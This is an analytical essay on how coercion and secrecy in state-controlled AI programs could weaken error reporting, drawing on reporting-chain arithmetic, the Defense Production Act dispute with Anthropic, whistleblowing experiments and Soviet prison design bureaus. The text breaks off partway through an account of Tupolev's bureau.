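# How coercion and secrecy in state AI programs would affect safety culture and error reporting

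## Coercion, secrecy and the path of an error report

Safety culture is the shared habits that determine whether people in an organization look for hazards, talk about them and act on them. International investigators popularized the term after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, and researchers have since studied it mostly in places like airlines, hospitals and power plants, where staff can quit and outsiders can inspect. But governments have also developed nuclear weapons, rockets and biological weapons using scientists who worked under threat, under secrecy rules, or both.

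Those programs now matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of these models. If a government took more control, the people testing the models would still make mistakes, and safety would depend a good deal on whether they felt able to report their mistakes to someone who could fix them.

### Two separate conditions

A coerced program is a research program whose staff work under threat of prison, violence, dismissal or harm to their families if they speak up, refuse a task or try to leave. Most employers can fire people, so the power to dismiss staff does not by itself make a program coerced. Coercion also comes in degrees, since the fear of losing a job is much weaker than the fear of a labor camp.

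Secrecy restricts the flow of information. A sequestered program is a research program closed off from outside scrutiny by secrecy rules, isolation or both, though its staff may be free to resign. Many such programs add compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what their own task requires, which also closes parts of the program off from each other.

A state program can be coercive, secret, both or neither, though the most notorious programs were both. The Human Genome Project was neither. Its scientists could leave when they liked, and they posted new DNA sequences online within about a day. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, was secret but not coercive, at least for its civilian scientists, who could resign. Soviet genetics under Stalin was coercive but mostly open. Biologists published in ordinary journals and argued at public meetings while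 the police arrested some of the best of them, including the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison in 1943. The Soviet prison design bureaus, where convicted engineers designed aircraft under guard, were both coercive and secret.

If coercion causes most of the harm to error reporting, a government could classify an AI project and still get honest reports from its staff, provided it did not coerce them. But if secrecy causes harm by itself, having willing staff will not be enough to ensure that errors are reported honestly.

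### Five steps

An error report is any message to someone who could act on it about a problem or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For a report to do any good, people must notice the problem, tell someone, pass the report up, act on it, and share the lesson. These five steps form the reporting chain.

In a hypothetical case, a government laboratory tests whether its new model will help an attacker break into a power company's network. Staff send the model 1,000 requests for such help. The server times out on the 400 longest and hardest requests before the model can answer, and the scoring program counts each blank as a refusal. The model responds to the other 600 and helps with 10 of them. The program therefore records 990 refusals and the laboratory declares a pass, although nobody knows what the model would do with the 400 requests it didn't answer.

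First, someone has to notice the error. An engineer who compares the scores with the server's logs will see the blanks. If compartmentalization restricts the logs to one team and the scores to another, nobody can make that comparison, and the error goes unreported.

Then she has to tell someone about the error. Suppose she wrote the scoring program herself. Under non-punitive reporting, which protects people who report their own or others' honest mistakes, she faces only brief embarrassment. In a laboratory where a failed test can lead to a charge of sabotage, she has a strong reason to fix the program quietly and leave the old result uncorrected.

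Her team leader must pass the news up to directors who have already told a minister that the model passed. The directors must act by rerunning the tests and holding back the model, which means missing a deadline. Finally, they must share the lesson, because other teams and laboratories may well use the same scoring program. A secret laboratory can handle the first four steps well and still leave the fault uncorrected elsewhere.

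*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) argues that in a state-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the technical teams who work directly with the models will be the first to know of a new risk, and the leadership will depend on them to report it. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every cognitive area.

On the face of it, coercion should do most harm at the second and third steps, where a person has to take bad news to someone more powerful. Secrecy should do most harm at the first and last steps. It may also weaken the fourth, because no regulator, journalist or rival can embarrass the directors into acting. But threats could also deter people from concealing faults, and staff may write more frankly in a classified memo that no reporter or plaintiff's lawyer will read. Determining whether these benefits outweigh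 the harms requires evidence.

Modest losses at each step add up quickly. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 59% of errors get through (0.9 multiplied by itself five times). If the chances of telling and passing up each fall to one in two, the figure drops to 18%. If noticing and sharing also fall to one in two, it drops below 6%. These probabilities are made up, and real steps affect one another. Staff who watch a director bury one report will hesitate to write the next, so a failure at the fourth step makes failure at the second more likely.

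### Four outcomes

Coercion and secrecy might change four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Candor about flaws means stating the faults one knows of, in one's own work and in other people's. Dissent is disagreement with a decision, and it can arise even when everyone accepts the facts. The engineer who reports 400 blanks is being candid. A colleague who has seen the corrected results and still opposes releasing the model is dissenting. Some organizations have a dissent channel, a formal route for staff to dispute technical or policy decisions internally.

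Whistleblowing is disclosing danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, for example to an inspector general, a legislator or a newspaper. The number of whistleblowers in a program is hard to interpret. There may be none because there is nothing to disclose or because everyone is frightened, and there may be many because of serious abuses, useless internal channels or unusually good legal protection.

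Quality covers whether the technology works and how much harm the program does to its staff, its neighbors and the eventual users. It can diverge from the other three outcomes. A program can deliver a working bomb on schedule while poisoning its workers, so a successful test is weak evidence that the reporting was sound.

### Degrees of state control over AI

State control is distinct from secrecy. Governments paid for most of the Human Genome Project, which published its data openly, and a private company can be very secretive. State control of AI can range from an ordinary contract, through compelled cooperation and government shareholding, to a project the state runs itself.

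A contract is the lightest form of coercion, though its terms can still cause disputes. The Pentagon initially agreed to a contract with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that barred uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language within 180 days, according to the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Governments can also use contracts to obtain information. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the secretary of defense to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

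### Compelled cooperation and the Defense Production Act

In the United States, the main tool of compulsion is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the law's three surviving parts. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains general provisions, including the power to gather information.

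The Defense Production Act's coercive powers are in Title I. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president require a company to put defense contracts ahead of its other work, and to accept such contracts if it can perform them. The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. A company that refuses risks criminal penalties.

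The Act limits coercion in two ways. Its priority power excludes "contracts of employment", so it binds the company but leaves the engineers free to resign. The original Title II, which authorized requisitioning, lapsed on June 30, 1953, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) told a House committee. A Title I order can therefore put heavy pressure on a company, but its laboratory would become a coerced program only if the staff were threatened.

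How far the Act applies to AI is unsettled. A Biden administration order, since rescinded, used Title VII to make AI companies report on training runs, red-team results (from tests in which people deliberately attack a model) and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The order makes it harder to argue that AI lies outside the Act altogether, but it only required information. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, with a deadline of that Friday, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Rozenshtein reads this as a threat under Title I and argues that its legality would depend on exactly what the government demanded.

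One possible demand was for Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could say that this is the same model, with the same weights, sold on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. This matters because federal rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Similarly, under guidance from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, contractors are to accept an order if they normally sell the item and can meet the delivery terms. But the allocation clause is so broad that Rozenshtein thinks it arguably gives the government the stronger case.

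The other possible demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove safety limits from the model itself. This looks much more like ordering a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies believe the Act covers products a company does not ordinarily make, but he thinks Congress would have to say so clearly. In the government's favor, the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Courts may still refuse, as a magistrate judge did in one of the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, although the FBI was relying on a weaker statute. Compelled retraining would also raise a free speech question that no court has resolved.

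The dispute never led to a ruling under the Act. Lawfare reported that by the Friday deadline the administration had apparently dropped the threat, and had moved to a formal "supply chain risk" designation and a government-wide ban. But as Rozenshtein observes, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. This matters for error reporting because a company that fears what an official might do next has a reason to soften the bad news it gives that official, whether or not the official's legal theory is sound.

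The Act may also change soon. Congress extended it only to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap bill (Congressional Record, 2026) that became law in early September (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the new limit might not stop a president determined to use Title I.

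### Shares and state-run projects

A government that owns shares in an AI company has a financial interest in its success and perhaps some influence on its board. In June 2026 US officials were weighing federal stakes in leading AI companies, partly to pay dividends to households, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a stake of 50% (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). A few weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Some in Congress are wary of state shareholding in general, and a Senate panel wants limits and an oversight board for the Pentagon's own equity investments (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). Owning shares would give the government a financial reason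 to prefer good news, though it would not by itself threaten staff or classify their work.

A nationalized AI project, at the far end, is frontier AI development that a government owns or directly runs. An AI project is militarized if a defense or intelligence body runs it or is its main customer, so a private company working mainly for the military would also count. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse analyzes such a project without predicting or endorsing it, and suggests that the government might create one without formally nationalizing any company, by using the Defense Production Act to monopolize the computing power that large training runs need.

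That legal route is narrower than it sounds. The words Hastings-Woodhouse quotes about controlling distribution "in the marketplace" come from the U.S. Code's subsection on energy supplies. For computer chips, the president would have to rely on the general allocation power. Before using it to control distribution across the civilian market, the president would have to find that the chips were scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs could not otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian buyers.

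A state-run project would very probably be sequestered for fear of foreign theft. Its government would choose whether to use coercion as well.

### Kinds of evidence and a biased record

No single method can isolate the effects of coercion and secrecy on a dangerous research program, because nobody can run a full-scale experiment and the real cases differ in many other ways. Six kinds of evidence make up for some of one another's limitations.

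| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models and experiments | Whether punishment or secrecy alone changes what people report | Low stakes and short time spans |
| Histories | How fear and secrecy worked from day to day, over years | Many causes operate at once |
| Accident investigations | The step at which a warning stopped | Leaves out errors that people caught in time |
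| Comparisons in numbers | Whether a pattern holds across programs | Few programs and unreliable counts |
| Staff surveys | What people say they would report, and what they fear | The most frightened may not answer honestly |
| Contrary cases | Whether a secret program can be safe, and with what help | The program often controls the evidence |

The last weakness in the table affects nearly everything known about secret programs, because the owner of a closed program decides what to release and has obvious reasons to publicize successes and withhold failures. A small example is CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified CIA report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. The most detailed public account of how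 it operates dates from 1979. Outsiders can read about the early success but have almost no means of checking how well the system has worked in the decades since.

Comparing published incident counts can make a secret program look safer than an open one. If an open program made 20 serious errors and published 18, while a secret program made 40 and published 5, the secret program would look more than three times as safe despite making twice as many errors.

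The bias can also make a program look worse than comparable ones. When a regime falls, its successors may open the archives and publish the worst of what they find, while similar programs in surviving states stay closed. Large disasters also leave traces that near misses do not, particularly if contamination crosses a border. A low error count from a closed program is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe, and little can be inferred from a famous catastrophe about how a program ran day to day. Internal papers that staff wrote before the outcome was known are usually better evidence than an official history.

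Even those papers need different handling under secrecy and under coercion. A secret program can lock away an honest logbook that a historian may find fifty years later, whereas an engineer who fears arrest may never write the fault down.

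## Models and experiments on why people report or hide errors

Economists usually model an error report as a choice by one person. Someone who knows of a fault weighs the good that a fix would do against what it might cost her to speak up. She reports if

*q × B > r × K + b*

where *q* is the chance that her report leads to a fix, *B* is how much she values the fix, *r* is the chance that someone punishes her for reporting, *K* is how bad the punishment would be, and *b* is the blame she expects for the fault itself, weighted by how likely it is.

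Suppose the engineer from the earlier example, whose scoring program counted 400 unanswered requests as refusals, values a correction at 100 points. She thinks there is an even chance that the directors will act, so the expected benefit of reporting is 50 points. In an ordinary laboratory, she sees a 10% risk of losing a promotion worth 200 points, which is an expected loss of 20, and she puts the expected blame at 10. She reports the error because the expected benefit is greater than the total expected loss of 30 points.

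In a coerced program the punishment might be prison, which she rates at 10,000 points. A 1% risk of prison is an expected loss of 100 points, so she keeps quiet. She would do the same at any risk above 0.4%, so a program that imprisoned only one in 200 people who reported errors would get no reports from people who weigh the outcomes as she does.

Secrecy can silence her without any threat. Suppose the ordinary penalties still apply, but compartmentalization stops her from reaching the people who run the test, so the chance of a fix falls to 20%. She then stays silent, because the expected good is 20 points and the penalties are 30. If the chance falls to 5%, she stays silent even under a perfect ban on retaliation, because the blame alone outweighs the good she expects to do.

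Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, use a similar formula for a factory worker whose manager has harassed her. She gains something from reporting and more if the company responds, and she reports if these gains outweigh the retaliation she expects. The retaliation she expects depends on the chance that her report leaks and on how sure her manager would then be that she had complained. A report can leak without malice, because a manager sent for retraining can guess that somebody complained. Rerunning a safety test likewise reveals that somebody doubted the first result.

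### Losses along the chain

A person's willingness to report an error is not enough, because losses compound over the five steps of the reporting chain. If each step passes on 80% of the reports it receives, 33% get through the whole chain, and if each passes on 95%, 77% do. An inspector who looked at only one step might well find 80% acceptable and miss how many reports are lost overall.

Even a flawless hotline that raised the telling step from 80% to 100% would lift the total only from 33% to 41%. Passing a report up is also rarely a single step. If four managers must each forward it, and each does so 80% of the time, the chain has eight steps and the total falls to 17%. A laboratory that answers to a ministry or a general staff will probably have more layers of management than a private company of the same size.

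A fault is more likely to be reported successfully if two people notice it and report it through separate routes. If each report has a 33% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 55%. Compartmentalization reduces this benefit because fewer people can notice any given fault, and those who can may all have the same boss.

### Low counts and hidden errors

Low counts of reported errors can mislead an organization's own leaders as well as outsiders. Suppose one laboratory makes 100 errors and its staff report 60% of them, while another makes 200 and its staff report 20%. The first laboratory's directors see 60 reports, and 40 errors go unreported. The second laboratory's directors see 40 reports, and 160 errors go unreported. A minister who rewarded the lower count would reward the more dangerous laboratory and give staff at the safer one a reason to report less.

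The best-known evidence of this comes from hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected fewer errors where nurses thought well of their manager and their unit, but found more detected errors in those units. She argued that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

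The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*. Edmondson then had a second researcher, who did not know her findings, observe and interview the staff. In the two units with the most reports, nurses described mistakes as normal to document and said they were never afraid to tell the nurse manager, because the drugs were so toxic. A nurse in one of the more punitive units said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" (Harvard Magazine, *Secret Errors Kill*). Edmondson calls the atmosphere in the open units psychological safety, meaning that people don't expect to be humiliated or punished for speaking up.

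This observational study covered only eight units and did not randomly assign nurses to strict or lenient managers. The well-liked managers may have run units with sicker patients and more complicated drugs, which would produce more real errors. The independent interviews make that less likely to be the whole explanation but cannot rule it out. Later research on nursing units has also found the opposite pattern, with fewer reported errors where staff had stronger safety habits. The two results are compatible because good habits can both reduce mistakes and increase reporting, so the number of reported errors can rise or fall. That number is therefore hard to interpret without an independent estimate of how many errors occurred.

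Edmondson found these differences between wards of the same hospital and attributed them to particular doctors and nurse managers. If that holds elsewhere, a humane team leader might preserve some candor inside a harsh program, and a bullying one could destroy it even where the written rules are excellent.

### Yes men

A report can also get through every step but arrive with its content changed. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed how ordinary performance pay could cause this even without threats.

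The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss wants to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. An employee can measure it, and the harder he works, the better his measurement. The boss has only a rougher estimate. If neither will ever learn the true number, she can encourage effort only by rewarding him when his estimate is close to hers. This works up to a point, because a careful measurement and her estimate both tend to be near the truth. But if he can guess her estimate, he can also earn the reward by moving his answer toward it.

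Suppose the head of a laboratory believes that a model helps attackers with 2% of their requests. A tester measures 10% but reports 5%. She concludes that the problem is a little worse than she thought, when the evidence suggested it was five times worse. Even if she suspects that he moved the figure toward her own estimate, she has trouble correcting for it because she can't tell how far he moved it.

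Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. That advice would be hard to follow in a coerced program, because the threat of prison is itself a very strong incentive, and the scientific director may have no power to remove it.

The model depends on nobody learning the true answer later. A rocket engineer who tells his boss what the boss wants to hear about a valve risks being exposed at the launch. A tester who understates how often an AI model helps attackers may never be exposed, especially if the dangerous requests are rare or the attacks happen far away. By this reasoning, flattery should distort safety estimates more than performance estimates within the same program, because performance gets tested anyway.

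### Loyalty against competence

"Dictators and Their Viziers", by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models how rulers choose subordinates. According to the political scientist Gehlbach, it was the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A vizier here is any close deputy who could help overthrow the ruler.

The argument depends on how well the vizier can judge whether a plot will succeed. Suppose half of all plots would succeed, and the vizier gains 10 points by joining a successful plot and loses 15 by joining a failed one. A vizier who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones expects to lose 2.5 points by joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier who can tell them apart joins the strong half, which are the ones the ruler most needed him to expose. A harsher penalty for failed plotters doesn't deter him, since he only joins plots he expects to succeed. An insecure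 ruler may therefore prefer a vizier who is worse at judging plots.

In a dangerous research program, telling a serious hazard from a harmless one takes the same kind of judgment. If a government picks the head of a laboratory for loyalty at the expense of that judgment, the engineers may honestly report every fault to someone who cannot tell which ones matter. The damage would then occur at the fourth step, acting on the report, and protecting the engineers who report faults would not fix it.

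It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on this model. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the model's two authors calls it a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. It also concerns people with a real chance of seizing power or helping someone else do so, which might describe the head of a national AI project or its chief of security, but not the person who maintains the scoring program.

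### An experiment with deniability

If fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, making a report harder to trace to the person who made it should produce more reports. Boudreau and colleagues tested this at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers analyzed 2,143 of the interviews and dropped the rest, mainly because one interviewer had not followed the protocol.

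They assigned workers at random to different versions of the survey. In the ordinary version, the interviewer recorded whatever the worker said. In the version they call hard garbling, the system kept every "yes" and changed 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". The interviewer explained this before asking the questions.

Suppose 10 workers in every 100 say "yes". The system changes 18 of the other 90 answers to "yes", so the file contains 28. A manager who got hold of the file would know that only 10 of those 28 workers, or 36%, had really complained. The researchers can still recover the true total. From the 28%, they subtract the 20% that the system would add if everybody said "no". They then divide the remaining 8% by 80%, the share of "no" answers that the system leaves alone, to get 10%.

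| Behavior by the supervisor | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling, in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 | 271% |

For each kind of abuse, roughly one more worker in 20 was willing to report it once they could plausibly deny having done so. These absolute increases are more informative than the relative ones, which look enormous for physical and sexual harassment partly because so few workers reported either when asked directly. Boudreau and colleagues also tried having interviewers chat about family and hobbies first, and leaving out questions that would identify the worker's team, but found no significant increase in reporting from either method.

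Workers in the garbled version also heard that the system made it "safe to report an issue", so reassurance might explain some of the effect, as the researchers acknowledge. Either way, workers' silence in the ordinary survey did not mean that nothing had happened.

The better data also changed the estimates of how threats and sexual harassment were distributed across the company's teams. In an estimated 72% of production teams, the supervisor had threatened at least one worker, and 40% of teams had at least one victim of sexual harassment. A team with one victim of sexual harassment had only an 8% chance of having a second, so a company that waited for two complaints before investigating a supervisor would miss most cases. Compartmentalization could create the same problem for technical faults by leaving many of them with a single witness.

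Garbling would work poorly for technical reports. Mixing in false answers can protect someone who gives a yes-or-no answer, but the details of a message about 400 timed-out requests would point to the few people who had access to the logs. A laboratory could still use a garbled survey to estimate how many staff had seen somebody alter a test result in the past year. The directors would learn how widespread the problem was, but not which results to distrust.

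The method also depends on workers trusting that the system really does change the answers. In Bangladesh, a respected university institute ran the survey. Staff who thought a security service was listening to the call would have little reason to trust the system.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Protecting people who report wrongdoing can weaken a later step in the handling of their reports. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes a laboratory game with 600 people, nearly all students, across six versions of the rules. In each round, an employer could profit by breaking a rule at a bystander's expense. An employee saw what the employer did and could report it, truthfully or falsely. A prosecutor then decided whether to pay for an investigation, and the employer decided whether to fire the employee. Some employees were more productive than their potential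 replacements, and some were less.

One version gave employees no protection, and another barred the employer from firing anyone who had made a report.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| More productive employees who reported real misbehavior | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported real misbehavior | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who made false reports | 14% | 38% |
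| Less productive employees who made false reports | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |

Protection produced more true reports and many more false ones, mostly because less productive employees filed false reports to keep their jobs. Prosecutors responded by investigating fewer reports. Multiplying the reporting rate by the investigation rate gives a rough estimate of the net effect. For more productive employees, about 60% of real misbehavior was reported and investigated when there was no protection (64% times 93%), compared with about 58% when there was. For less productive employees, protection lowered the share from 71% to 63%. Employers misbehaved at least as often with protection as without it.

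In another version, an employee got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misbehavior. False reports became much rarer and employers misbehaved less. This rule may not work as well for safety reports, because the employees in the game knew for certain whether their employer had misbehaved. An engineer who sees something odd in a test log often does not know whether it is a fault. If the law protects her only when she turns out to be right, she has a reason to wait until she is sure, and a near miss may turn into an accident in the meantime. False reports are also a smaller worry where checking is quick. The team could check the server log for those 400 requests in a few minutes, whereas a fraud investigation may take years.

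Employers retaliated even in this mild setting, and some were evidently willing to lose money to get rid of a whistleblower. Without protection, employers fired about 30% of the productive employees who had reported and 1% of those who had not, although the replacement would earn them less.

Mechtenberg and colleagues cite the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, who argue that a formal promise of anonymity may do little when only a few people knew of the misbehavior, because the employer can guess who reported it. Compartmentalization further reduces the number of people who know, so someone on a highly classified team of four could be identified even after using an anonymous hotline.

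### Rewards and an uninformed public

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested how payment and public opinion together affect whistleblowing, with 471 participants in California. Managers could break the law to raise their firm's income, at a cost to other participants who played the public. Employees shared in the gain and chose whether to report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost them a small sum, but in some sessions they received a reward that more than covered it. In some sessions the public could also send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face, and in some the public did not know that the manager's conduct had cost them money.

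| What the public knew | Could the public judge? | Would report, no reward | Would report, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm | No | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of the harm | No | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised reporting sharply in three of the four settings and had no effect in the fourth, where the public knew of the harm but had no way to respond. Butler and colleagues did not predict this difference and can only speculate about the reason. It could also be partly due to chance, since the study spread about 200 employees over eight conditions. In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the economic and legal literature, Bigus and Momsen (2023) report that, in theory, rewards strengthen incentives to expose corporate misconduct but can have unwanted side effects.

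In the researchers' statistical model, the prospect of public judgment cut reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public did not know about the harm. Employees seem to have expected an uninformed public to see them as disloyal. A scientist in a sequestered program is in a similar position, because she cannot explain the danger to outsiders without revealing more secrets. The parallel is loose, because public disapproval in the experiment was a frowning face on a screen, whereas the scientist could be charged with treason.

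### When fear or secrecy might help

There is a serious case on the other side, that fear makes people more careful and secrecy lets them write more frankly.

Schmolke and Utikal (2016) provide the closest experimental support for the benefits of punishment. In their laboratory experiment, rewards, fines for staying silent and even plain commands all made people more likely to report misconduct, and fines had the strongest effect. However, nobody was fined for making an honest mistake.

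In the opening formula, a threat to punish concealment can make reporting the better choice. The engineer in the earlier example faces a 1% risk of prison if she reports. Reporting brings 50 points of expected good, minus 100 for the risk of prison and 10 for blame, which leaves her 60 points worse off. But if hiding the fault carries the same 10,000-point prison penalty, she should report once the chance of being caught hiding it exceeds 0.6%.

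A coercive program could, in principle, get honest reports by making concealment more dangerous than confession. But to discover concealment, it would need other people who can read the logs, repeat the tests and compare results, and compartmentalization prevents them from doing so. In a program that combines harsh penalties with tight compartments, people who report a fault therefore risk a punishment they could probably avoid by hiding it.

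Fear could still make up for reduced reporting by preventing errors. In the laboratory with 100 errors and a 60% reporting rate, 40 errors go unreported. If fear cut the reporting rate to 20%, it would also have to cut the number of errors to 50 just to keep the unreported ones at 40. Fear might do that for careless slips, such as skipping an item on a checklist, but this seems much less likely in research, where many errors come from not yet understanding the system. Frightened people can also avoid mistakes by avoiding decisions, as Soviet officials did after a harsher secrecy law.

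The argument that secrecy protects frank talk has some theoretical support. *Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (Castro-Pires, 2023) models an organization in which a manager privately sees evidence of a worker's effort and the owner must get the manager to evaluate the worker honestly. Under certain conditions, the owner does better by reducing transparency inside the organization. The model is about performance ratings, so it supports closed discussion of technical faults only indirectly. The experiment by Butler and colleagues also supports the argument in one respect, since employees were more willing to report when an uninformed public could not judge them.

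Much of this benefit comes from hiding who made the report, which does not require hiding the fault. Confidential reporting schemes in aviation withhold reporters' names but circulate the lessons. A classified program may instead hide the fault from everyone who could learn from it, while the reporter's superiors know who she is.

Researchers could get better evidence on whether fear helps by planting known faults in the work of many teams, randomly varying the penalties for mistakes and for concealment, and counting how many planted faults each team reported. They would also need to count each team's new errors, because fear helps only if it prevents enough errors to make up for the lost reports. For secrecy, they could give teams the same flawed design to review, tell half of them that outsiders would read their comments, and compare how many flaws each group wrote down. If the teams that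 didn't expect outside readers named more flaws, and the designers fixed more of them, that would be good evidence for the benefits of secrecy.

### Threats that no experiment has used

None of these researchers threatened anyone with prison, violence or harm to a relative, and no ethics board would let them. In the Hamburg game, an employee who lost his job lost 40 points, worth about €2.70 if the organizers picked that round for payment. Reporting cost Butler's participants $2.50 before any reward. The garment workers had more to fear, since a supervisor could make their lives miserable, but they were answering a survey and could leave the factory.

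The formula predicts less reporting as the penalty for reporting grows, but it leaves out other ways people might respond to a larger penalty. They might inform on colleagues to protect themselves, stop looking for faults so that they have nothing to report, or become so used to the danger that they report faults anyway.

The experiments leave out other features of a weapons laboratory or a secret AI project. None varied how much of the work each person could see, so none measured the effect of compartmentalization. The laboratory sessions lasted about two hours, which is too short for anyone to see a director suppress a colleague's report and learn from it. The experiments in Bangladesh, Hamburg and California all asked people to report someone else's misconduct, whereas the engineer with the faulty scoring program has to report her own mistake. Edmondson's nurses came closest to her position,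 but they were not randomly assigned to their wards.

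## Histories of scientists who worked under threat

The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Saddam Hussein's Iraq routinely made threats that no ethics board would allow in an experiment. All three built weapons with people they had imprisoned or could imprison at will. Nearly all of this work was also secret, so the histories show the combined effects of threats and secrecy better than the effects of either alone.

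The evidence comes mainly from archives and memoirs. Police and ministry archives record orders, sentences and headcounts, but not the faults that engineers successfully hid. Memoirs describe conversations that nobody wrote down at the time, but only survivors wrote them, often decades later. Most Soviet files stayed closed until the 1990s, and *Gulag Studies amid Rising Political Repression and War* (Johnson, 2025) describes how repression in Russia is again making research harder.

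### Soviet prison design bureaus

A sharashka was a secret research or design bureau where the Soviet police made imprisoned scientists and engineers work in their own fields. The historian Asif Siddiqi used archives to study these bureaus in *Scientists and Specialists in the Gulag* (2015). *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarizes his finding that the bureaus came in three waves, in the early 1930s, the late 1930s and the late 1940s, each coinciding with a purge of educated people. Industrial managers clashed with the police over the first bureaus, which closed for a time when the repression eased after 1931.

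In May 1930 the Soviet authorities issued a secret circular ordering that specialists convicted of "wrecking", or sabotage, be put to work on police premises. Soon afterward the police confined about nineteen plague and tularemia experts in a former convent and made them work on biological weapons. A reputation for skill could itself lead to arrest. Siddiqi found that the police, mistakenly believing that forced labor was free, arrested people because their professions were useful, such as geologists for the mines.

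Prisoners in a sharashka lived much better than those in an ordinary camp, so they had much to lose by displeasing their jailers. They might also gain their freedom by succeeding. In *Labour equivalent to a feat*, a study of a prison bureau at an aircraft engine plant in Kazan, Nuriev finds that prisoners hoped to be released if they solved the assigned problem. The bureau did deliver engines. Nuriev admires the prisoners, as his title shows, and his article is better evidence of what they built than of what they kept quiet about.

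The most famous prisoner was the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. The police arrested him in 1937 on an invented charge of selling military secrets to the Nazis, and in late 1938 Stalin authorized a prison at Bolshevo, near Moscow, where prisoners would design bombers, according to Russian Life's *Andrey Tupolev*. The state let men it had convicted of betraying it design its bombers, which suggests that at least some officials did not believe the charges.

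Leonid Kerber, an aircraft radio specialist, wrote the best-known inside account of Tupolev's bureau. According to Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich*, the police arrested him in April 1938, and he received eight years in the camps for sabotage and "criminal agitation". He spent time in a camp in the Arkhangelsk region before the police moved him to the bureau in early 1940. After his release in May 1941 he stayed on as a civilian employee, and in 1953 he became Tupolev's deputy for equipment.

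Kerber's memoir circulated underground in the Soviet Union, and an archive copy listed in OSA Archivum's *AS 1201. Tupolevskaia Sharaga* dates from 1971. Soviet authorities suppressed much of the Tupolev biography he wrote two years later, as HistoryNet reports, and the uncensored text was published in the United States as *Stalin's Aviation Gulag*. Kerber had no censor to please when he wrote the memoir for the underground, but he was describing events from thirty years earlier, and its main subject, Tupolev, was his friend and former boss. The memoir is probably reliable on daily life in the bureau, less so on exact conversations, and least of all on Tupolev's own mistakes.

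### What prisoners could say about a design

Kerber tells one story about dissent. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, wanted a four-engine bomber that could fly high and far and also dive on its target. Tupolev thought such a large aircraft was poorly suited to diving and proposed a smaller one with two engines. Beria was furious, but he took the question to Stalin, and the prisoners got permission to first build the smaller aircraft, which became the Tu-2.

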